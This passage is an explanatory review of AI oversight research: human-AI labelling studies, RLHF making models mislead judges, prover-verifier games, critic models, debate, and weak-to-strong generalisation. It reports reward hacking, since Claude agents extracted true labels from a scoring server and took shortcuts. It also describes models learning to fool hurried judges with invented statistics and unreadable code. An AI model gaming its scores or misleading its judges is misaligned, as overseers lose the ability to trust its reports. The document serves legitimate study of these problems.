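When the model is right 75% of the time, overruling it raises accuracy only if c is more than three times r. When it is right 95% of the time, c must be more than nineteen times r. The same judge can therefore go from improving a model's answers to making them worse just because the model has got better. Accuracy isn't all that matters, though. If the question is whether an agent's next action is dangerous, a developer may gladly accept nineteen false alarms to prevent one disaster.

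### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022 to try out sandwiching. The data company Surge AI recruited ten people, paid at least $20 an hour, and assigned five to each of two tasks. One group answered four-choice exam questions, at levels from high school to professional. The other answered four-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, although reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Everyone answered 100 questions with the help of an Anthropic chat assistant, which they could question freely, and another 100 without it.

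| Who answered | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, choosing the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did much better than either people or the assistant alone. But the averages exclude the best participant in each of the two groups, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, already better than the assistant. Excluding them followed the sandwiching design, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. The software also showed participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Labellers don't get that feedback on questions without an outcome check. Even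 with this feedback, the group's combined vote on exam questions was wrong 19% of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a less flattering explanation for the exam results: participants may have answered what they already knew and accepted the assistant's word for the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern fits that explanation, but the longer conversations may simply be a sign of harder questions.

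As a rough calculation, suppose that people working alone either know the answer or guess among four options. A score of 57% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and copy the assistant on the other 57% of questions, where it is also right 57% of the time, they will score about 76%. They actually scored 75%, which they could have done without spotting any mistakes in the assistant's reasoning.

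The same calculation for the reading questions gives 72%, five points below the actual score, so the conversations may have helped on those questions. Participants asked the assistant for quotations and checked them against the story. On the exam questions, they could check the assistant only against their own knowledge. That knowledge helps less as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

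### When people would have done better to copy the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions on which participants were unlikely to know more than the model. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

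In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one per subject. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They typically took about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by submitting the model's own answers.

The researchers' figures also show roughly why participants scored four points lower than the model. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those (38%) right. Since they scored 71% overall, they must have given wrong answers to about 18% of the questions that the model got right. They corrected the model's errors at about twice the rate at which they replaced its correct answers with wrong ones, but they needed to correct errors at more than three times that rate to score higher than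 this model.

Some of the 72 successes had little to do with oversight. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, though it had been wrong when the researchers asked it. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it won't help against a model that is consistently wrong.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation began. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers' planned tests did not show a reliable benefit. A later analysis suggested that the arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong. Overseers care most about those cases, so the idea deserves a larger test.

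### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people many more resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had already done well on a smaller version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web, without using AI, to check whether the answer was right. In total, they did around 1,700 hours of research.

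Half of them also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one question offered two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the list suggested looking up the word that differed between them. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Neither did better than the 75% they would have got by accepting GPT-4's answers. The quality of the lists was part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

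After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and someone who confirms three of these may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a different statement. People's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research was still of some use.

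Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches alone and scored 73%, though this group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. People who had both GPT-4's answer and a web search scored 74%. If GPT-4 and the people searching alone had made independent mistakes, at least one of them would have been right on 93% of the questions, so people who had both seem to have been unable to tell which to believe when the two disagreed.

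Hiding the model's answer until people have done their own research might help, but Recchia and colleagues point out that an overseer may be able to guess the answer anyway. Someone judging whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model will say, and may work for a company that would like that answer to be true.

### Does training teach models to fool their judges?

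The models in those experiments stayed the same. In practice, developers train models on people's verdicts, which in theory should leave the mistakes that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained their models.

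Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could read both the text and the model's argument for one of the answers. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own inputs. Each task used 250 questions. After RLHF, the models were hardly any better at either task, but people approved many more of their wrong answers.

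| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 30% | 48% |

After the model was trained with the first reward model, people's verdicts on its answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Its arguments had become more consistent, and some contained invented statistics. Its programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on running them. One faulty program passed every test that its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

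The critique comes from Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll. While trying to build on the work, they noticed that their copy of the reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They found that the training software had cut each story to 482 tokens (the word fragments that models read), about a tenth of the average story's length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given any of the story. Because the reading model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

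Fluri and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer base model and room for the model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn to answer questions. It may not explain why the original model's accuracy fell as the reward rose, since this didn't happen in the rerun even with the cut stories. They didn't test the other reward models or repeat the part with human judges.

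Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply published with Fluri, Chandna and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real labellers don't have time to check a whole article. That fairly describes some labelling, but in the original paper they presented their training as standard practice and didn't mention that they had cut the stories.

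The dispute is about why the arguments became misleading. People still approved 65% or 70% of the wrong answers they saw, so the study shows that a model can become much better at fooling hurried readers without getting better at the task. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this. The programming result is somewhat stronger. Wen and colleagues designed the reward there to imitate human judgement, after noticing that their judges tended to try only a few simple tests. It agreed with a judge's verdicts almost as closely as two judges agreed with each other. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but Fluri and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

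### Training models to be easier to check

Training can also make correct answers hard to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions difficult to evaluate. A program checked the answers, so this happened without any labeller making a mistake. The reward did not depend on whether people could follow the solutions.

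Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned the most for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

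The sneaky role kept the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, because the prover would learn to fake them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The prover was not trained on these people's verdicts, so what it learned about convincing a small model, honestly or dishonestly, carried over to people.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but was less accurate than the model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also needs an answer key to train the verifier and to decide whether to reward the prover. A developer could train a model this way on mathematics in the hope that it would also write checkable solutions to questions without an outcome check, but this experiment didn't test that. The method also produces a model that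 has practised fooling people, which a developer would have to keep away from users.

### Critics that look for bugs

Another approach gives the judge a second model that points out errors in the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code that ChatGPT had written. They compared its reviews with those of contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, and they could run the code and look things up.

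Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors did in programs with planted flaws. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, other contractors preferred the model's review to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the programming library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find.

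Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. A labeller who believes in an imaginary bug will mark down a correct program. Critic models that reported more imaginary bugs also tended to find more real ones, and the researchers did not know which balance between the two would produce the best labels.

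CriticGPT also found mistakes in real training data. OpenAI ran it on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and asked people to look again when it reported a problem. In 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critic, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The gap probably overstates the benefit, since the first group looked only at answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its comments may have influenced them. Still, CriticGPT found these problems even though most of the answers weren't code and it had been trained to review only code.

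None of these figures measures whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code. McAleese and colleagues said that testing this would be ideal but was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would help. They also said it might not, because a critic can correct some of people's errors but introduce others, and labellers who all use the same critic will share its errors.

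### Debate in front of a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that judges can follow an argument about a question they could not answer alone. The results with human judges are mixed. According to Kirchner and colleagues, a 2022 study by Parrish and others found that debates written by people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In two later studies, by Michael and others in 2023 and Khan and others in 2024, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

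That comparison depends heavily on how the adviser behaves. In these studies, the researchers told it which answer to defend and assigned it the wrong one half the time, so someone who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. This is a sensible way to test whether people can resist persuasive arguments for wrong answers, and Khan's team found that stronger advisers misled their judges more. But a developer who asks a good model a question normally gets the model's best answer. Suppose that answer is right 90% of the time, and judges reach 80% accuracy after a debate. The judges would do much better than someone who always believed the adviser in these studies, but they would do better still by accepting the model's answer.

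Recchia and colleagues ran experiments with "open consultancy", in which an adviser chooses which side to argue. As of 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it. In their first experiment, some participants read arguments for both answers, which was close to a short debate. Those participants did no better overall. They may have done better when the model was wrong, but this still needs confirming.

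Most of the debate experiments have also used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debater could supply the missing information with a quotation that the software had checked. A labeller judging a more capable model may have all the information and still not understand it. For example, a verified quotation from a program confirms that a line is there without showing whether it is safe. Success on the reading task is therefore better evidence that debate works when a dispute depends on finding the right passage than when it depends on what a passage implies.

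### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope to use that reasoning to predict a harmful answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested this on small open models that had lost some of their safety training when developers taught them to reason. The researchers gave the models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. Seven graduate students in computer science read the request and the reasoning, but not the answer, and predicted whether the model would refuse.

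The students judged 60 cases, with these results:

| | Saw 100 labelled examples first | Saw no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| F1 score for predicting safe answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between students, after allowing for chance | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The students' accuracy was 76% or 78%, but up to 75% of the answers in the study's data were unsafe, so always predicting "unsafe" might have done about as well. The F1 scores show more clearly how much trouble the students had with the safe answers. There were only seven students, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance, but the examples evidently didn't help much. Students who had seen them said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which turned out to mean very little.

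The students also found the work exhausting. One estimated that learning the task by studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours, or more than seven minutes per example, and another estimated 20 hours. More time might not have helped, because the reasoning often didn't match the answer. For example, the reasoning could describe a request as illegal and the answer could still fulfil it. GPT-4.1 also struggled when given the same text.

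A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 100 examples did better than the students or GPT-4.1, using the model's internal activity instead of its words. The text therefore seems to have lacked information that the internal activity contained, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The study is small, though, and covers only one kind of behaviour in models that had received no further safety training. An automatic grader labelled which answers were unsafe, so some of the students' apparent mistakes may have been labelling errors.

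### Would more time and better pay change the results?

The participants in these experiments were paid better than critics might assume. The table shows their pay as an hourly rate for the time they spent on the questions. This answers part of the natural objection that the participants were hurried and badly paid, and that motivated experts would do much better.

| Experiment | Time for each question | Approximate hourly pay at that pace |
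|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | up to 3 minutes | $30, or $60 when right |
| Bowman and colleagues, reading | up to 5 minutes | at least $20 |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with a model | about 7 minutes | £17, including instructions and other tests |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | up to 10 minutes | $6 to $54, depending on the verdict and stated confidence |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | about 20 minutes | $52, and later another $45 when right |

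The objection about time is right for the reading tasks. Unaided people scored 49% when they had five minutes, but readers without a limit reach about 94%. In Wen's study, the answer key came from people who had read the texts at their own pace. These experiments therefore can't show that a question is too hard for people, because people had already answered it. They show what happens when a company buys quick verdicts in bulk, as it does for training. They are less informative about a developer who can pay someone to spend a day on a single answer.

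The experiments that gave people more time are stronger evidence. OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and still missed planted bugs that the models found. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes and full access to the web. In the second wave, the researchers allowed more time and added $15 for every correct answer. Few people used the extra time, and those who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74%, the same as in the first wave. Those who also received GPT-4's list of suggestions scored 75%, up from 72%. Other instructions also changed between the waves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

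Everyone in Recchia's first experiment could earn a bonus, but the researchers told only a randomly chosen group about it. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect. However, it was only £6, and to earn it, a participant had to question the model so effectively that another model could gain ten percentage points by imitating their approach. Nobody managed this, so the result is weak evidence about what a generous reward for accuracy would do.

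These experiments also don't show how the best specialists would perform. Most deliberately used people who didn't know the subject. McAleese and colleagues used experienced programmers, but thought that others could surely be found who would beat the models of the time. In the HealthBench study, by contrast, physicians worked in their own field and could no longer improve the newest models' answers.

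Differences between people may matter more than pay. Among the ten who searched the web without AI, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had GPT-4's answer. Two others scored 50% and 58%. If all ten had been equally good, their scores on 48 questions would typically have varied by about six points around the average by chance, but the actual spread was twice that. The two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded were also far ahead of their groups. A developer could get much better labels by finding such people and paying them well. But it would need questions with known answers to find them, and would then have to assume that the people who do best on those are also the best judges of questions nobody can check.

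## Experiments in which a weaker model takes the place of the human labeller

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Researchers can run the same kind of test much faster by having a small AI model label examples for a much larger one, then measuring how well the larger model performs after training on those labels. The results may show what to expect if people one day become weaker than the models they supervise.

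Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, including Leike, introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They thought the large model might learn to copy the small one, mistakes included, because the training rewards matching its labels. Or it might already be able to do the task after reading so much text, and need the labels only to identify which task people want done. It could then outperform the small model, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation.

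### Three models and a ratio

The experiment needs a task with known answers, and has four steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on half of the data with the true labels.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, where it will make some mistakes.
3. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning the best the student could have done with perfect supervision.

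The researchers then test all three models on new questions and calculate

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.6. A student that does only as well as its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with true labels scores 1.

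In this example, a student with a perfect ratio of 1 would still get a fifth of the questions wrong, so a high ratio doesn't mean high accuracy. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 65% and the ceiling model 68%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the ratio by 0.33.

### Good results on language, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as common sense and ethics, a collection of chess puzzles, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which of two answers a labeller preferred.

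| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Gap recovered with the most helpful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 0.5 with better supervisors | nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | higher, especially for the largest students |
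| Preferences between chatbot answers | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | about 0.3 to 0.4 |

The addition that helped on language tasks rewards the student for trusting its own opinion. Instead of training on the supervisor's label alone, the student trains on a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student predicts "no", which counts as 0, the target probability of "yes" is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. Training therefore pushes the student further towards "no".

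Training in small steps helped on chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on. This method resembles Leike's plan of using assistants to train better assistants, but it barely helped on the language tasks and did not help on preferences.

To get the figure of 0.3 to 0.4 for preferences, the researchers first trained the student to write the kinds of answers it would be comparing, which a developer could also do. But they also stopped the training when accuracy against the true labels was highest. They call this cheating, because a developer without true labels would not know when to stop.

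In his 2024 talk, Leike said that reward modelling was the task that mattered and that he didn't much care about the language tasks. The lines on his chart for reward modelling were "basically mostly flat", meaning that larger students did little better than smaller ones with the same supervisor. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. Once models are smarter than the people who label their outputs, those people will be weak supervisors, and if the same result holds, training on their labels will leave much of a model's ability unused.

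Leike raised the objection that a model that doesn't use its full ability may be harmless. He answered that developers also use models as reward models and as monitors that look for misbehaviour. If detecting misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it, a monitor that used its full ability could catch an agent of similar size. A monitor that has only learned to flag what its labellers would have flagged will miss any misbehaviour they would have overlooked.

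### People are not small models

Leike cautioned that people differ from small models, so this is reasoning by analogy and not a proof. The details of the experiment make this caveat more important than it sounds. Leike also said that people were not yet weak supervisors.

On the preference task, the "true" labels were the choices of OpenAI's labellers. The ceiling model was therefore trained in the usual way, on human judgements, while the student was trained on a small model's imitation of them. The flat lines show that a poor imitation of people's preferences is a bad way to teach those preferences to a larger model, not that human labels fail. To apply the result to human labelling, we have to assume that people's judgements will one day match the truth as poorly as the small model's labels matched people's judgements.

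That seems more plausible for some questions than for others. A user remains an authority on which answer they like better, however clever the model becomes, whereas the small model was never an authority on what people like. But a person judging whether a million lines of code contain a backdoor could be as far from the truth as the small model was, or further.

The experiment may be too optimistic about how well future models will avoid copying human labellers' errors. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no similar practice predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did.

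Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the student can easily copy its supervisor. They added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average gap recovered on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05. In a separate test with random label errors, the student did far better than its supervisor because the errors had no pattern to copy. As in Egashira's experiments with faulty checkers, the kind of error mattered as well as the number.

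Optimism may also be misplaced because the large models had probably read people answering similar questions online. They may have had the ability only because people had demonstrated it, which won't be true of abilities that no person has. To check this, the researchers tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a newer model whose ceiling was 74.9%. The newer model reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap. So the effect does not depend entirely on human examples, though people can still recognise everything in those pictures.

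On balance, the flat result is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on poor labels will work out what its labellers should have said. It is a much weaker basis for forecasts about RLHF, because it doesn't show when people will become poor labellers or on which questions. Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third-graders supervise the strongest models, which would at least replace the small model with people.

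### Nine agents and 800 hours

The result on preferences also depended on the methods available in 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that the company had asked Claude to find better ones. Leike was again one of the researchers. The supervisor was an open Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

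Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was 0.23, close to what Burns and colleagues had found with very different models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five days. They came up with their own ideas, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned the score. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

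Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the project, describe several of the methods. One of them, which scored 0.78, starts by asking the untrained student for its own preference, using several wordings and both orders of the two answers. It then estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and combines the two opinions into a corrected label. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B but is right only 60% of the time on questions like this. Then

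odds that A is better = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 2.7 to 1

The corrected label gives A a 73% chance, so it favours the student's answer over the supervisor's. After training on the corrected labels, the student makes better predictions, and the process repeats.

This works well if the student knows the answer and has no reason to hide it. But a method that lets the student overrule its supervisor, including the 2023 method that rewards confidence, will also let it do so when the supervisor is right and the student is consistently wrong. Burns and colleagues listed among their assumptions that a model fresh from its initial training won't be deceptive. A monitor meant to catch a dangerous model depends heavily on that assumption.

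The comparison with people also favoured the agents. Two people worked for seven days, or about 112 hours, against 800 hours for the agents, and the people only tuned existing methods. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues say, the test questions in effect became practice questions. Some of the 0.97 probably comes from choosing whatever happened to score well on them.

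Tests on other data are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to checking solutions to mathematics and programming problems, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming, because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate there.

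The first attempt to transfer a method to a large model failed. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, and the gain was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was the one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues think they may have asked Sonnet 4 for its opinion too crudely, since they had it choose A or B immediately, without reasoning. With one trial of one method, it's too early to say whether the gains disappear in larger models.

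The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On the programming data, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out true labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and recommend that people inspect both the results and the methods of any automated researcher.

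The project makes it harder to argue that weak labels can never convey people's preferences to a stronger model. However, the gap between its two models was much smaller than in most of the 2023 experiments, and Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score.

### Less convenient data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models, using a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. The group then tried to improve the results by having the student relabel its own training data, by removing suspicious labels and by changing the training objective, but almost none of these methods helped consistently. Training that rewarded confidence did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a real effect was weak. The group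 cautions that larger models might respond differently.

EleutherAI suggests that the student can beat its supervisor because it starts with a strong leaning towards the truth, which is a more familiar pattern than the supervisor's habits. The training data fit those habits better than they fit the truth, so with enough training the student learns the habits instead. Burns and colleagues saw this happen when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly imply that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

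If the model favours familiar patterns, the method works only as well as those patterns match what people want. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a method that uses no supervisor. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The researchers invented a person who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, since the idea of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun.

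Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make such methods look too good. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of doing well on hard ones. Their datasets had one of three problems:

- Something other than the truth stands out. In one dataset, politicians' and others' public statements had a label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the researchers asked for accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by politics.
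- Nearly all the examples have the same label. In one test, 99% or 100% of the computer commands used for training were safe, and the method had to learn to recognise malicious ones.
- Some questions have no definite answer. The researchers mixed political opinions with mathematics problems, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

No method did reliably well on any of these, and combining several methods helped only partly. Judging whether an agent's work harmed someone involves all three problems. Harm is rare, the polite confirmations that fill a transcript are easier to notice than the harm, and people can disagree about what counts. The 2023 method that rewards confidence also required assuming that half of the answers in each batch were "yes". Burns and colleagues say that for other data, the share of "yes" answers should be estimated from the supervisor's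 labels. If the supervisor overlooks most of the harm, that estimate will be far too low.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires less of the supervisor by having the weak model criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling them, on the grounds that a comment can be useful even if the critic couldn't have given a verdict. The strong model's scores on reasoning and alignment benchmarks improved during training. The method depends on the criticism not being misleading, which was also a problem for the contractors who worked with CriticGPT.

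### Fuzzy tasks in 2025

By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall than he had ever been, but hard fuzzy tasks were an exception. In *Alignment is not solved*, he guessed that his team had made little progress on these tasks because the ones with labels don't benefit from extra reasoning.

If he is right, the problem may be which tasks have labels. People can label a fuzzy task quickly when a first impression is enough, but those are the tasks on which long reasoning is least likely to help. Tasks that need long reasoning take experts hours to label, so few datasets exist. The later TASTE study, which used an hour of expert time per label, weakly supports this explanation. The best model scored higher with long reasoning than with brief reasoning, though the difference could be chance.

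Leike did not think the lack of progress had to be fatal, because models were still readable. He argued that developers don't have to align a superintelligence, only a model about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they will be able to follow its work because it is in their own field. If the model has poor taste in research, it can try many ideas, and other copies can repeat the experiments with the most interesting results. Repetition will expose flukes, but copies of one model may all misinterpret a result in the same way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that the research will become harder for people to judge as agents design more elaborate experiments.

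Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is less hopeful about the same period. Its author expects that much of the misbehaviour in current models comes from poor grading during training on tasks that are hard to check. If so, labels are already too weak on some tasks, even though people can still read what the models write. This is the author's judgement, not the result of an experiment that varied the grading.

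### A measure that needs the answers

Leike also named weak-to-strong generalisation as an area where researchers had made progress measurable, using the performance gap recovered. Progress is measurable in the experiments, but the measure needs true labels both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have those labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

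Without true labels, a developer can still measure how often the student and the supervisor disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of those questions, so the student could be 20 points more accurate than the supervisor, 20 points less accurate, or anything in between. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, a student that predicts probabilities or other numbers beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. But a developer would want true labels to check whether those assumptions hold for the task.

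Using the best experts' labels as the truth doesn't solve the problem either. If the experts are right on 90% of the questions, a student that is always right will score 90% against their labels, while one that copies all their answers, including the mistakes, will score 100%. The measure would then reward imitating people, which is the failure that Burns and colleagues were most worried about.

Researchers can look for tasks that people do badly but that have known answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses one in which the model has to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. People find this hard, but the researchers know who wrote the posts. Such tasks allow a fair test of whether a method can bring out an ability that people lack. They also tend to be clear questions with factual answers. Some failures have no such test, and Anthropic said of its August study that certain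 failures are too rare or too recent for a benchmark to exist.

A developer would therefore have to choose a method by testing it on tasks with known answers, then trust it on tasks without them. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalises correctly, somebody needs to verify this with a better signal than ordinary human supervision. Anthropic hopes that methods found on tasks with a clear score will also work on fuzzy tasks, such as judging how well a model plans a research project. In its own project, one of two methods failed when the researchers moved it from chatbot answers to computer code, and they discovered this only because they could run the code.

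## Tests that manufacture the missing answer

A developer without an answer key can create cases whose answers it already knows. Airports similarly send bags with dummy weapons past their security staff. Nobody knows how many real weapons get through, but the airport can count how many dummies the staff catch. Researchers test AI oversight in the same way, by planting flaws in answers or staging situations in which a model might misbehave. They can also use partial answers from specialists who don't know the full answer.

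### Adding a flaw on purpose

In his 2023 talk, Leike said that a good test of an oversight method needs a task from real use that people can't judge reliably on their own, and that it also needs a known answer. Such tasks are rare. The trick he recommended, which he credited to his colleague William Saunders, has five steps:

1. Take a question that somebody really asked a model, along with the model's answer.
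2. Copy the answer and add a flaw to the copy.
3. Show each judge one of the two versions, chosen at random.
4. Give some of the judges, also chosen at random, an assistant that points out problems, and let the others work alone.
5. Ask each judge whether the answer is the flawed version and, if so, what the flaw is.

The researchers never find out how good the original was, but they can score the judges' verdicts because the altered copy is almost certainly worse. Each judge sees only one version, since comparing the two would make the flaw easy to spot, and an overseer in real use has no clean copy to compare against.

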